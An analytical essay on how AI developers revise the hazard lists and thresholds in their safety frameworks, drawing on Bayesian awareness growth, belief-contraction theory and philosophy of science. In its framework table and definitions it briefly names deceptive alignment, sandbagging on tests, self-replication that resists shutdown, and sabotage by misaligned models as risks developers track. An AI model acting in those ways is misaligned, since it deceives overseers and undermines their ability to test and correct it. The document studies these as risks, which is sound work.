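# How AI developers revise the hazards in their safety frameworks: reasoned revision or drift

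## What safety frameworks cover and how developers choose the hazards

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe harms its models might help to cause, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a test shows a real danger. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, more companies promised to write their own. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how these documents change, Zhu (2026) counts twelve developers that have written one.

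Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Between versions, developers have added and removed hazards and changed the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. Some of these changes are surely justified, since nobody in 2023 knew much about what the models of 2026 would do. But a company can also have commercial reasons to prefer a shorter list or a higher threshold, copy a competitor, or lose track of why it included a hazard.

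### One hazard, from threat model to safeguard

Biological weapons are probably the easiest hazard to follow through a framework, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second edition, has every step.

Developers begin with a threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, the steps involved, and what the AI model contributes. In OpenAI's threat model, a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, creates a known weapon. The AI model makes up for some of the expert knowledge and laboratory practice the novice lacks. OpenAI worries that this would make terror attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent.

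OpenAI uses this to derive capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives novices enough help, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021, to create known biological or chemical threats. Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with the model and what they could do without it. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent or, when connected to laboratory equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

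Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so OpenAI's testers measure proxies. Their tests cover five stages of making such a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include tasks such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way around refusals. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI uses slower studies, sometimes done in a laboratory, to check whether the automated tests are reliable. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has reached the threshold and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

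The last step is to require safeguards. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High threshold, it requires protection against theft and against misuse by customers. Its examples of protection against misuse include refusals that hold up against attempts to trick the model, monitoring that catches malicious users in time, and access limited to trusted users. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

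Each step depends on the one before. Testers look for the abilities that the threat model describes, and the safeguards take effect when the committee finds that a model has crossed a threshold. A hazard that is not on the list goes through none of these steps, although the company may still address it under another policy.

### Three kinds of change

A developer can change which hazards it lists. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its Tracked Categories, which have thresholds, to its Research Categories, which it is still studying.

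A developer can also keep a hazard and change its threshold. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Zhu found that version 3.0 has no such figure and refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Such changes are common enough that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate headings for two of them, one on automated AI research and one on novel biological and chemical weapons.

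A developer can also change what it promises to do. When Meta revised its framework in 2026, it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a model at its high risk threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, describes sandboxing, blocking and monitoring, which are changes of the same kind.

Whether developers revise their hazards through reasoning or drift is a question about the list of hazards and their thresholds. Promises matter here only when they bear on the list or the thresholds. For example, a company that drops a hazard, or raises the threshold for it, loosens its promise about that hazard without changing the promise's wording.

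"Threshold" has two meanings in the field: the ability that makes a model dangerous, and the later judgement that its safeguards make it safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, separates the two in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Here, "capability threshold" refers only to the ability. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

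The table lists the framework versions that five developers have published. The dates come from Zhu, and the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) gives the same dates for Anthropic's versions up to 3.3. The right-hand column shortens the developers' headings.

| Developer | Version and date | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (Sep 2023) | Catastrophic misuse; autonomous replication |
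| | 2.0 (Oct 2024), 2.1 (Mar 2025), 2.2 (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyberattack (under investigation) |
| | 3.0 (Feb 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (Apr 2026), 3.3 (May 2026), 3.4 (Jul 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research |
| OpenAI | Beta (Dec 2023) | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy |
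| | 2 (Apr 2025) | Tracked: biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement. Research: long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (May 2024) | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research |
| | 2.0 (Feb 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research; deceptive alignment |
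| | 3.0 (Sep 2025), 3.1 (Apr 2026) | As in 2.0, with harmful manipulation added and deceptive alignment widened to misalignment |
| Meta | 1.1 (Feb 2025) | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons |
| | 2 (Apr 2026) | As in 1.1, with loss of control added |
| xAI | Two drafts (Feb 2025), Aug 2025, Dec 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control |
| | Jun 2026 | Hazards assessed as "systemic risks" |

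A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In deceptive alignment, the model hides this from the people overseeing it. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could.

The headings vary in breadth, so the number of headings is little guide to how much a framework covers. "Malicious use" could include most of the hazards on OpenAI's list. A company can also have more than one list in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026, has risk tiers for cyber offence, all four kinds of weapon, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is missing from OpenAI's other list.

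Two of the five frameworks may change again soon. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, on 18 August 2026, that a new Preparedness Framework was coming. OpenAI's explanation, reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, is that its models are approaching or crossing thresholds it first outlined in a document largely from 2023. The April 2025 edition still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI used it in *Path to Astra* to place a model at a Critical threshold for the first time. OpenAI's *Safety* news page has no new edition among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

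Anthropic is considering an update to version 3.4 meant to preserve human control over the development of new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. The article relays a TechCrunch report on an amended filing for Anthropic's share offering. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table lists the latest versions in Zhu's collection, whose newest document dates from the end of July 2026.

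### Why only some hazards

AI models can do harm in many ways that the table does not list. According to the Forum, developers handle most of these under ordinary risk policies, and a framework adds a layer of protection for the few that those policies might not contain. That layer can require a developer to hold back a finished model or stop work on the next one, and the Forum argues that companies should keep such demanding measures in proportion to the danger. It points to nuclear energy, finance and national security, where people also separate manageable risks from those that call for exceptional precautions.

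To find candidates, analysts work from both ends. They start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help bring it about, or they start with something a model can do and ask where it could lead. Forecasts, expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises then fill in the steps. The Frontier Model Forum names four features that make a hazard suitable for a framework:

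- The model adds risk beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow.
- The harm would be severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible path to it, even if an unlikely one.
- It would arrive at once or be impossible to reverse, leaving little time to react.

The Forum reports that its members are close to agreement on covering three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Every member covers at least two of them. The agreement is loose because the members do not share a measure of severity. The Forum describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's financial threshold is about ten times higher, so a hazard could meet the Forum's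 threshold but not OpenAI's.

OpenAI has the more explicit rule. It drew partly on Meta's framework for five criteria, and a hazard becomes a Tracked Category if it meets them all:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path by which frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, would enable the severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
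3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area leads to harm above OpenAI's bar.
4. Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The fourth criterion depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. OpenAI excludes frontier AI from the comparison and uses, for example, the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. Meta, as the Forum describes its approach, counts other companies' frontier models as existing tools. Under Meta's approach, a hazard could stop qualifying because a competitor had released a dangerous model, even though the world had become no safer. The Forum raises a related concern about "risk creep", in which many models each add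 too little risk to cross a threshold but the total keeps growing.

Four of OpenAI's five criteria correspond fairly closely to the Forum's four features. The remaining one, measurability, concerns the quality of the tests rather than the hazard and what it could do to people. Since OpenAI requires all five, a hazard that is plausible, severe, new and irreversible still fails if nobody has worked out how to test for it. Failing for that reason is no evidence that the hazard is safe, and it could even be grounds for more concern, since the developer would have trouble noticing that a model was close to posing it.

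OpenAI partly acknowledges this. Its Research Categories cover hazards that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, including some that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI puts autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a model to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, in this group because it considers the threat model immature. Requiring hazards to be measurable has some justification, because a framework's measures take effect when a model reaches a threshold, and developers can't tell when that happens without a test.

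OpenAI commits to much less for hazards in its Research Categories than for those in its Tracked Categories. It says it will develop the threat model, improve the measurements and publish summaries where feasible. It lists a possible response to each hazard but sets no High or Critical thresholds. A hazard may be missing from the Tracked Categories because it is too small, because it builds up too slowly, because older tools can do the same damage, or because no good test exists, and the list alone does not show which reason applies.

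OpenAI attributed its April 2025 revision partly to experience, saying that research and deployment over the previous year had brought "greater clarity on how to prioritize and approach categories of risk". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that key risk areas were "being downgraded and excluded", and warned that the official change log was incomplete.

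The revision may reflect learning, in which people found out something about the hazards, or about how to sort them, and changed the list because of it. A more suspicious reading is that it reflects drift, a series of small steps that each looked sensible to whoever took them, while nobody judged the overall result against the hazard. Either process could produce the same edit. What evidence in the reasons given, the timing, or the company's later actions would let an outsider tell which it was?

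## When it is rational to add or drop a possibility

To tell reasoned revision from drift, an outsider needs some idea of how to reason well about a list of hazards. Philosophers and economists have studied the general question of how a person should change her beliefs when she thinks of a possibility she had missed, or when she gives up a belief she held. They have not agreed on a rule for either case, but their arguments show which changes need a reason and what kind of reason would be enough.

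### What ordinary updating leaves out

The standard theory of rational belief is Bayesian. A person gives each possibility a probability, called her credence, and her credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. When she learns that A is true, her new credence in any other claim B becomes the credence she already had in B given A:

P_new(B) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Suppose an analyst assumes that AI will some day cause a severe disaster, and asks which hazard will cause the first one. She gives biological weapons a probability of 0.5, cyberattack 0.3 and chemical weapons 0.2. If she then learns that it will not be a cyberattack, she drops the 0.3 and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.7. This is called conditionalisation. Biological weapons rise to about 0.71 and chemical weapons to about 0.29, still in the ratio 5 to 2.

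Conditionalisation only moves probability among possibilities already on a developer's list. A hazard she has never considered has no probability to update. A hazard she has given a probability of zero stays at zero, because the probability of the hazard and the evidence together can't be larger than the probability of the hazard alone. Karni and Vierø (2013) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism* that, in the Bayesian picture, the set of live possibilities can only shrink as information comes in.

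People often discover possibilities they had not considered. Karni and Vierø give the example of Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck or for turning back but could not have listed the discovery of a new continent among the outcomes of his voyage. They also describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls, but the doctors, who knew about the disease, saw no link between it and the water.

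Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two forms of it using the example of someone wondering what the local cinema is showing. She has thought of thrillers and comedies. Her list expands if she realises that the film could be a drama. It gets finer if she realises that a film in French or German could use easy or difficult language, because each old possibility then splits in two.

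### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø propose a rule for awareness growth, which they call reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility appears, the person takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, so that the ratio between any two of them stays the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P_new(A) / P_new(B)

Say the analyst thinks of a fourth hazard, harmful manipulation, and gives it a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the others, so she multiplies each old probability by 0.8. Biological weapons go from 0.5 to 0.40, cyberattack from 0.3 to 0.24 and chemical weapons from 0.2 to 0.16. Their ratio stays at 5 to 3 to 2. If she later rules out manipulation, conditionalisation returns the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which is why the rule has "reverse" in its name.

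Karni and Vierø derive this from choices between bets. Before she thinks of manipulation, the analyst should be indifferent between a bet that pays $30 if the disaster is biological and one that pays $50 if it is a cyberattack, since each is worth $15 on average (assuming she values each extra dollar equally). Neither bet pays if the disaster comes from manipulation, so learning that manipulation is possible seems to give her no reason to prefer one to the other. With the new probabilities both are worth $12, and she is still indifferent. Karni and Vierø take as an axiom that such a discovery doesn't change her preference between bets like these. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, this yields the fixed ratios.

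The rule does not fix how much probability the new possibility should get. The analyst could have given manipulation 0.02 or 0.6 and still kept the ratios. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism also does not fix the probabilities a person starts with. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but it means that nobody can use the theory to show that a new hazard is likely enough to matter.

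### When the ratios should move

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one example, you see your partner, who said she had to work late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now think an affair is less likely than before, relative to the two of them just being warm friends, and this sensible change breaks the rule.

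The same can happen with hazards. Suppose the analyst had always pictured a human attacker, and now realises that a model could start an attack by itself. Any of her three hazards could come about in this way, and she gives this possibility a probability of 0.2. In that case, she thinks a cyberattack is by far the most likely hazard, at 0.8, because a model needs only a computer to carry one out, and she gives the other two 0.1 each. Otherwise, she keeps her old probabilities, including 0.3 for a cyberattack. Her new credence in a cyberattack is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.40.

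| Hazard | At first | After adding manipulation at 0.2 | After considering attacks that a model starts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Cyberattack | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Chemical weapons | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Manipulation | not considered | 0.20 | not considered |

In the last column, biological weapons and cyberattack are almost level, although the analyst has run no new test and read no new report.

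A defender of the rule could split the change into two steps, in which the analyst first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps her ratios, then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps for her to learn from. They do accept the rule when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones being compared, as may be true of manipulation in the third column.

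Mahtani (2020) raises a different objection in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, and I think her two examples are the hardest for any rule of this type to handle.

In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then you realize there may be another tenant. If every old ratio has to stay fixed, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, so the other tenant gets 0. The natural response is to lower Bob and the landlord equally, say to 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. Your credence that the singer is a tenant then rises to 0.6.

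In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you reasoned as you did about the flat, you would lower heads and lion equally and conclude that a fair coin is more likely to land tails than heads. Heads should stay at 0.5, while lion and Stonehenge share the other 0.5.

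The two cases have the same structure and the same starting numbers, yet they need opposite treatment. Steele and Stefánsson's restricted version of the rule, which applies only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, gives a good answer for the flat but the wrong one for the coin. Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction would get both right. She thinks the theory leaves out attitudes people already have towards things they have never consciously considered. For example, another tenant would hardly surprise you on a first visit to what looks like shared housing, but would astonish you if you were an old friend of both men and knew the flat well. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani's cases by separating two stages. The person first works out how their set of possibilities has changed, and only then extends their beliefs to the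 new set.

Mahtani's problem arises whenever a new hazard falls under an existing heading in a list. Suppose an analyst has assigned 0.5 to biological weapons while picturing only attacks on people, and then thinks of attacks on crops. If she reached 0.5 by adding up the kinds of attack she could think of, the total should probably rise, as in the tenants example. If she reached it from an overall estimate of how many groups want such weapons, crops may only take a share of the existing 0.5, as in the Stonehenge example. She can't tell which applies from the numbers alone, so she has to remember how she reached the 0.5.

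### Leaving room for the unknown

In all of these examples, the person wrongly treats her starting list as complete. She could instead add a line for "something not yet thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. If the analyst gives the catch-all a probability of 0.10 and shrinks the rest in proportion, biological weapons get 0.45, cyberattack 0.27 and chemical weapons 0.18. When she thinks of manipulation, she can take its probability from the catch-all, perhaps 0.06 of the 0.10, and leave the probabilities of the other named hazards unchanged.

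de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends this approach. In her view ordinary Bayesianism copes well with awareness growth, because thinking of something new consists in being able to tell apart possibilities that were previously lumped together. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can have a sensible credence in "every other way the world might be", given that she cannot say what those ways are. In their later book, Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the person suspects she has left out of her own reasoning.

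Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. The extended theory derives these people's beliefs about how likely such discoveries are from their choices. Past experience is also a guide to how much probability to reserve for unforeseen possibilities. Someone who has had to add to her list at every revision has good reason to reserve more than someone whose list has needed no additions for decades.

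Steele and Stefánsson also argue for a constraint they call Awareness Reflection. If a person can say what her credences might be after her awareness grows, her credence today should equal the average of those future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose the analyst's credence in biological weapons is now 0.5, and she thinks a workshop next month is equally likely to leave it at 0.5 or lower it to 0.4. Her credence should already be 0.45. The constraint applies only if she expects to remain the same sort of reasoner, and it allows her credences to change by any amount when she encounters the new idea.

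The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to take the catch-all seriously, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it is the best of those they have thought of. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of the time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. Eliminating every rival one can name therefore gives only weak support to the remaining theory, unless there is reason to believe the list of rivals was nearly complete.

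If an analyst shows that a model cannot help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, she has shown that it is safe only to the extent that this list covers the ways it could be dangerous. She cannot test for hazards she has not identified. She can only look for them and keep some general precautions that don't depend on knowing what they are.

### Giving up a belief

The central theory of dropping possibilities comes from *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985), and is known as AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), two of the three had earlier worked on how legal codes change, a problem similar to revising a list of hazards.

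AGM deals in plain beliefs without probabilities. K is the set of everything a person is committed to believing, including all the logical consequences of her beliefs. Contraction means giving up a belief p without adopting its opposite. A person who contracts by "it will rain" is left with no view about rain. The theory writes the result as K ÷ p, and K + p for the set she gets by adding p and drawing the consequences. Contraction has six basic postulates:

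| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p still contains all its own logical consequences. |
| Success | K ÷ p does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p contains nothing that was not in K. |
| Vacuity | If p was not in K, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, giving up either has the same result. |
| Recovery | Adding p back restores everything: K is contained in (K ÷ p) + p. |

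The last postulate is based on the idea of minimal change, which is that a person should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. Suppose someone believes that novices can get hold of certain materials, and that if they can, a model could help them build a weapon. It follows that a model could help novices build a weapon. To give up that conclusion, she must also give up at least one of the two premises, but giving up both would usually be unnecessary.

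In the AGM method, someone who gives up a conclusion looks at the largest parts of her belief set that don't imply it, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected parts share. Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, which he called their entrenchment, and giving up the least entrenched first. She would normally give up a single reported fact before a law of nature. If two premises that together imply the conclusion are equally valuable, she may have to give up both.

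Recovery is the most disputed of the six. It looks right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where it seems wrong. You read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book is a novel, so you stop believing that she had any child. Later a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Recovery implies that you should again believe she had a son and a daughter, although your only source for that was the novel.

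Removing Recovery from the theory has been difficult. One replacement that looks milder, on which a person gives up only beliefs that contributed in some way to p, implies Recovery anyway. The most plausible method that avoids it, called severe withdrawal, has an odd result. If a scholar believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up under severe withdrawal without also losing the other, although the two are unrelated. The entry, last revised in July 2026, still lists constructing a plausible alternative for logically closed belief sets as an open issue.

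Whichever way that dispute goes, the Cleopatra case shows that when someone restores an abandoned belief, the details she should restore with it depend on why she abandoned it. If a developer dropped a hazard because its source was bad, and good evidence for the hazard turns up later, the developer has no reason to restore the old details about who would attack and how. If the developer dropped it to save effort, those details should probably be restored too. Developers can only make this distinction later if someone recorded the reason for dropping the hazard.

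Critics also question Inclusion. People usually stop believing something because they have learned something new, and what they learned should be in the new belief set, but a pure contraction cannot add it.

### Dropping a hazard without changing one's mind

An analyst can remove a hazard from a list while holding different beliefs about it. She might learn that the harm is impossible, in which case she sets its probability to zero and, as Karni and Vierø show, updates her other probabilities by ordinary conditionalisation. She might contract her beliefs, so that she no longer has a view on whether the harm is a real prospect. Or her beliefs might stay the same, and she might decide to spend her time on something else.

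In the last case, she is deciding what to pay attention to. Mahtani observes that a person can start or stop thinking about a proposition without becoming any more or less convinced of it. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could already factor it into her decision, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An analyst who has stopped tracking chemical weapons may still be aware of them in this sense, but her successors ten years later may not be.

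A decision about attention depends on costs and benefits as well as on probability. A simple expected-value rule is to track a hazard if

p × L × r > c

where p is the probability that the harm occurs in a given year if nobody tracks it, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of that loss that tracking would avert on average, and c is the yearly cost of tracking.

Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 1% chance this year of a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion. Tracking the hazard and adopting the safeguards that follow would cost $20 million and avert 5% of the expected loss, or $50 million, so she should track it.

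A year later, several other developers have released models that give attackers the same help. These releases have doubled the probability of the attack to 2%, which raises the expected loss to $2 billion. They also let attackers who meet safeguards on her company's model go elsewhere, so tracking now averts only 0.5% of the loss, or $10 million, and still costs $20 million. By the rule, the hazard should come off the list, even though its probability doubled that year.

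| | p | L | r | p × L × r | c | Track? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, first year | 1% | $100 billion | 5% | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Cyberattack, second year | 2% | $100 billion | 0.5% | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| A rarer, larger harm | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 10% | $100 million | $20 million | Yes |

A change in c can also change the answer. If the analyst's team has time for only three hazards, c has to include the good the team could do by working on a fourth instead. It may then be rational to drop a hazard because a more urgent one has appeared, even though nothing about the first has changed.

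The rule is easy to abuse. In the second year, the decision depends on whether r is above or below 1%, and hardly anyone could estimate r that precisely, so a company that wants a shorter list can choose a low estimate. It can also ignore losses to other people, who bear most of L, while the company itself pays all of c. If it had counted only the 1% of the damage that it would suffer itself, tracking would have been worth just $500,000 to it in the first year, and it would have dropped the hazard even then.

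Coordination is also a problem, because developers can each apply the rule correctly and still drop a hazard that they ought to be tracking together. Suppose ten developers each find that r is 0.5% when they act alone. If all ten tracked the hazard, attackers could not switch to a developer that didn't, and together the ten might avert 30% of the loss. In the second year that would be worth $600 million, at a joint cost of $200 million.

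r may also be low only because nobody has a good test yet. Suppose a $5 million research project has a one in four chance of producing a test that brings r back up to 5%. With that test, tracking in the second year would avert $100 million of harm and cost $20 million, for a gain of $80 million. A one in four chance of that gain is worth $20 million, four times the price of the research. It would therefore be rational for the analyst to keep studying the hazard after ceasing to track it.

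She can also work out in advance when to add the hazard back. With L at $100 billion, r at 0.5% and c at $20 million, tracking pays again once p passes 4%, twice its level when she dropped the hazard. But she probably relied on tracking to keep her estimate of p up to date. Unless someone keeps checking p, even with a cheap yearly review, it could pass 4% without anyone noticing.

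## Scientific change, organisational drift and six tests for a revision

The analyst in these examples kept the same standards while she revised her list, but developers often change both. OpenAI published its five criteria in the same document as the list it drew up using them, so the fact that the list meets the criteria is weak evidence that either is sound.

Scientists also revise their theories and their standards together, and philosophers have argued for decades about when it is rational to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* treats Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan as the three major writers who approached the question through the history of science. Researchers who study accidents have described how an organisation's standards can slip without anyone choosing to lower them.

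### Kuhn and the problems that get left behind

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) uses "paradigm" to mean the theories, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. He argues that a new paradigm changes which questions scientists think worth answering, as well as the answers. Some old problems pass to another science or come to seem unscientific.

Chemistry is one of his examples. Before Lavoisier's reforms in the late eighteenth century, chemists were supposed to explain why substances have the qualities they do. They could explain why metals resemble one another by saying that all metals contain phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped during burning. Lavoisier got rid of phlogiston without offering another explanation for the resemblance. For much of the nineteenth century, nobody faulted a chemical theory for failing to explain such qualities.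 Quantum mechanics later revived the problem, and chemists can now explain the colour of a compound.

On this view, a revised hazard list will probably lose something, and the loss alone is not a sign of bad faith. Laudan agrees with Kuhn in *The Philosophy of Progress* (1978), where he rejects the common belief that science progresses only if later theories keep every explanatory success of earlier ones.

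Kuhn thinks scientists give up a paradigm only after a growing sense that it has stopped working, so a reader who follows him would look for signs that the old framework was failing before the revision. These might be test results that did not fit its hazard categories. The reader would also check which hazards the new criteria exclude, as OpenAI's measurability criterion excludes hazards that have no test.

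Kuhn warns that arguments for a paradigm tend to be circular, because each paradigm more or less satisfies its own criteria. An outsider judging a revised hazard list can partly avoid this circularity by also applying the old criteria. Kuhn does think later theories are better at solving puzzles, and that a neutral observer could usually tell them from earlier ones by their accuracy and the number of problems they solve. But he sees "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community" for choosing between paradigms.

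That standard is a poor fit for a hazard list. Most of the people a biological attack would kill are outside the community that writes frameworks. A framework is also a promise as well as a set of beliefs. Chemists who stopped explaining the qualities of metals had never promised to continue, but governments and customers may have relied on a developer's statement that it tests for a hazard. If the developer changes its mind, it owes them notice and a reason.

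### Lakatos and the test of new predictions

Lakatos thought that Kuhn had turned scientific change into "a mystical conversion", and he wanted a rule for telling good changes from bad ones. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) shows why the rule of giving up a theory when an experiment contradicts it is too simple.

His example is Prout's theory that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, which seemed to refute the theory. But the measurement counted against it only if the chlorine was pure, and the chemists assumed it was because they trusted their purification methods. They could instead have kept Prout's theory and concluded that the methods were inadequate. The theory was eventually accepted, after physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds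 of atom with different weights.

Developers face the same choice when a model scores above the level they set in advance. They can conclude that the model is dangerous, that the test does not measure danger, or that they put the threshold in the wrong place, and the score alone doesn't show which is right. Lakatos advises trying to replace each of the conflicting assumptions and keeping the version that adds the most new content, provided that observations then bear some of it out. By content he means what a theory rules out. A developer that blames the test should therefore produce a better one that could give a result that would change its mind. If it only reinterprets the score, it removes the conflict but learns nothing.

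Lakatos calls a series of theories progressive if each one rules out more than its predecessor and some of the additional predictions come true. Otherwise the series is degenerating. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), a radio talk, gives Halley's comet as its example of progress. Halley used Newton's theory to calculate that the comet would return in seventy-two years, and it did, after both men had died. Lakatos contrasts this with Marxists, who he says predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrial society, then devised an explanation when it happened in Russia.

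For a hazard list, this means looking for claims that could turn out wrong. A developer might say which abilities it expects models to gain first, what kind of attacker will use them, or what sort of incident would show that it had misjudged a hazard. A threshold of "twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress" rules out more than one of "substantially accelerating" progress, so a developer that replaces the first with the second claims less, unless it adds something equally precise elsewhere.

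Applying Lakatos to hazards has a serious problem, because developers try to prevent the attacks they predict, whereas astronomers could not affect the comet's return. If the safeguards work, the prediction fails. Suppose a hazard would cause an incident with a probability of 10% a year, and safeguards cut that to 1%. The probability of five years without an incident is then about 95%, compared with 100% if the hazard were imaginary. Someone who began with even odds that the hazard was real should still put the probability at 49% after five quiet years. Without the safeguards, five quiet years would have had a probability of 59%, and the same person should lower their estimate to 37%. A developer therefore cannot cite a lack of incidents as a reason to drop a hazard without first considering how many incidents its own safeguards prevented.

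Lakatos also tells critics to be patient with a young research programme, because it may need decades to predict anything new, but developers write frameworks for models they expect to release within months.

### Laudan and aims that adjust to what is possible

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan set out his account against a picture in which scientists settle disputes about facts by appeal to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appeal to shared aims, but have nothing further to appeal to when they disagree about aims. Lugg (1986), in *An Alternative to the Traditional Model*, explains that Laudan thinks this picture overstates how much scientists can settle by appeal to methods and leaves too little room for reasoning about aims. Scientists can agree on an aim and still rationally prefer different methods. They can also criticise an aim because nobody could achieve it or because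 it conflicts with work they admire.

For Laudan, therefore, facts, methods and aims can each be grounds for revising the others. In *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* (1999), Cíntora calls this adjustment "typically non-simultaneous". For example, scientists might change a method because of a new fact, and only later give up an aim that the new method shows to be unachievable.

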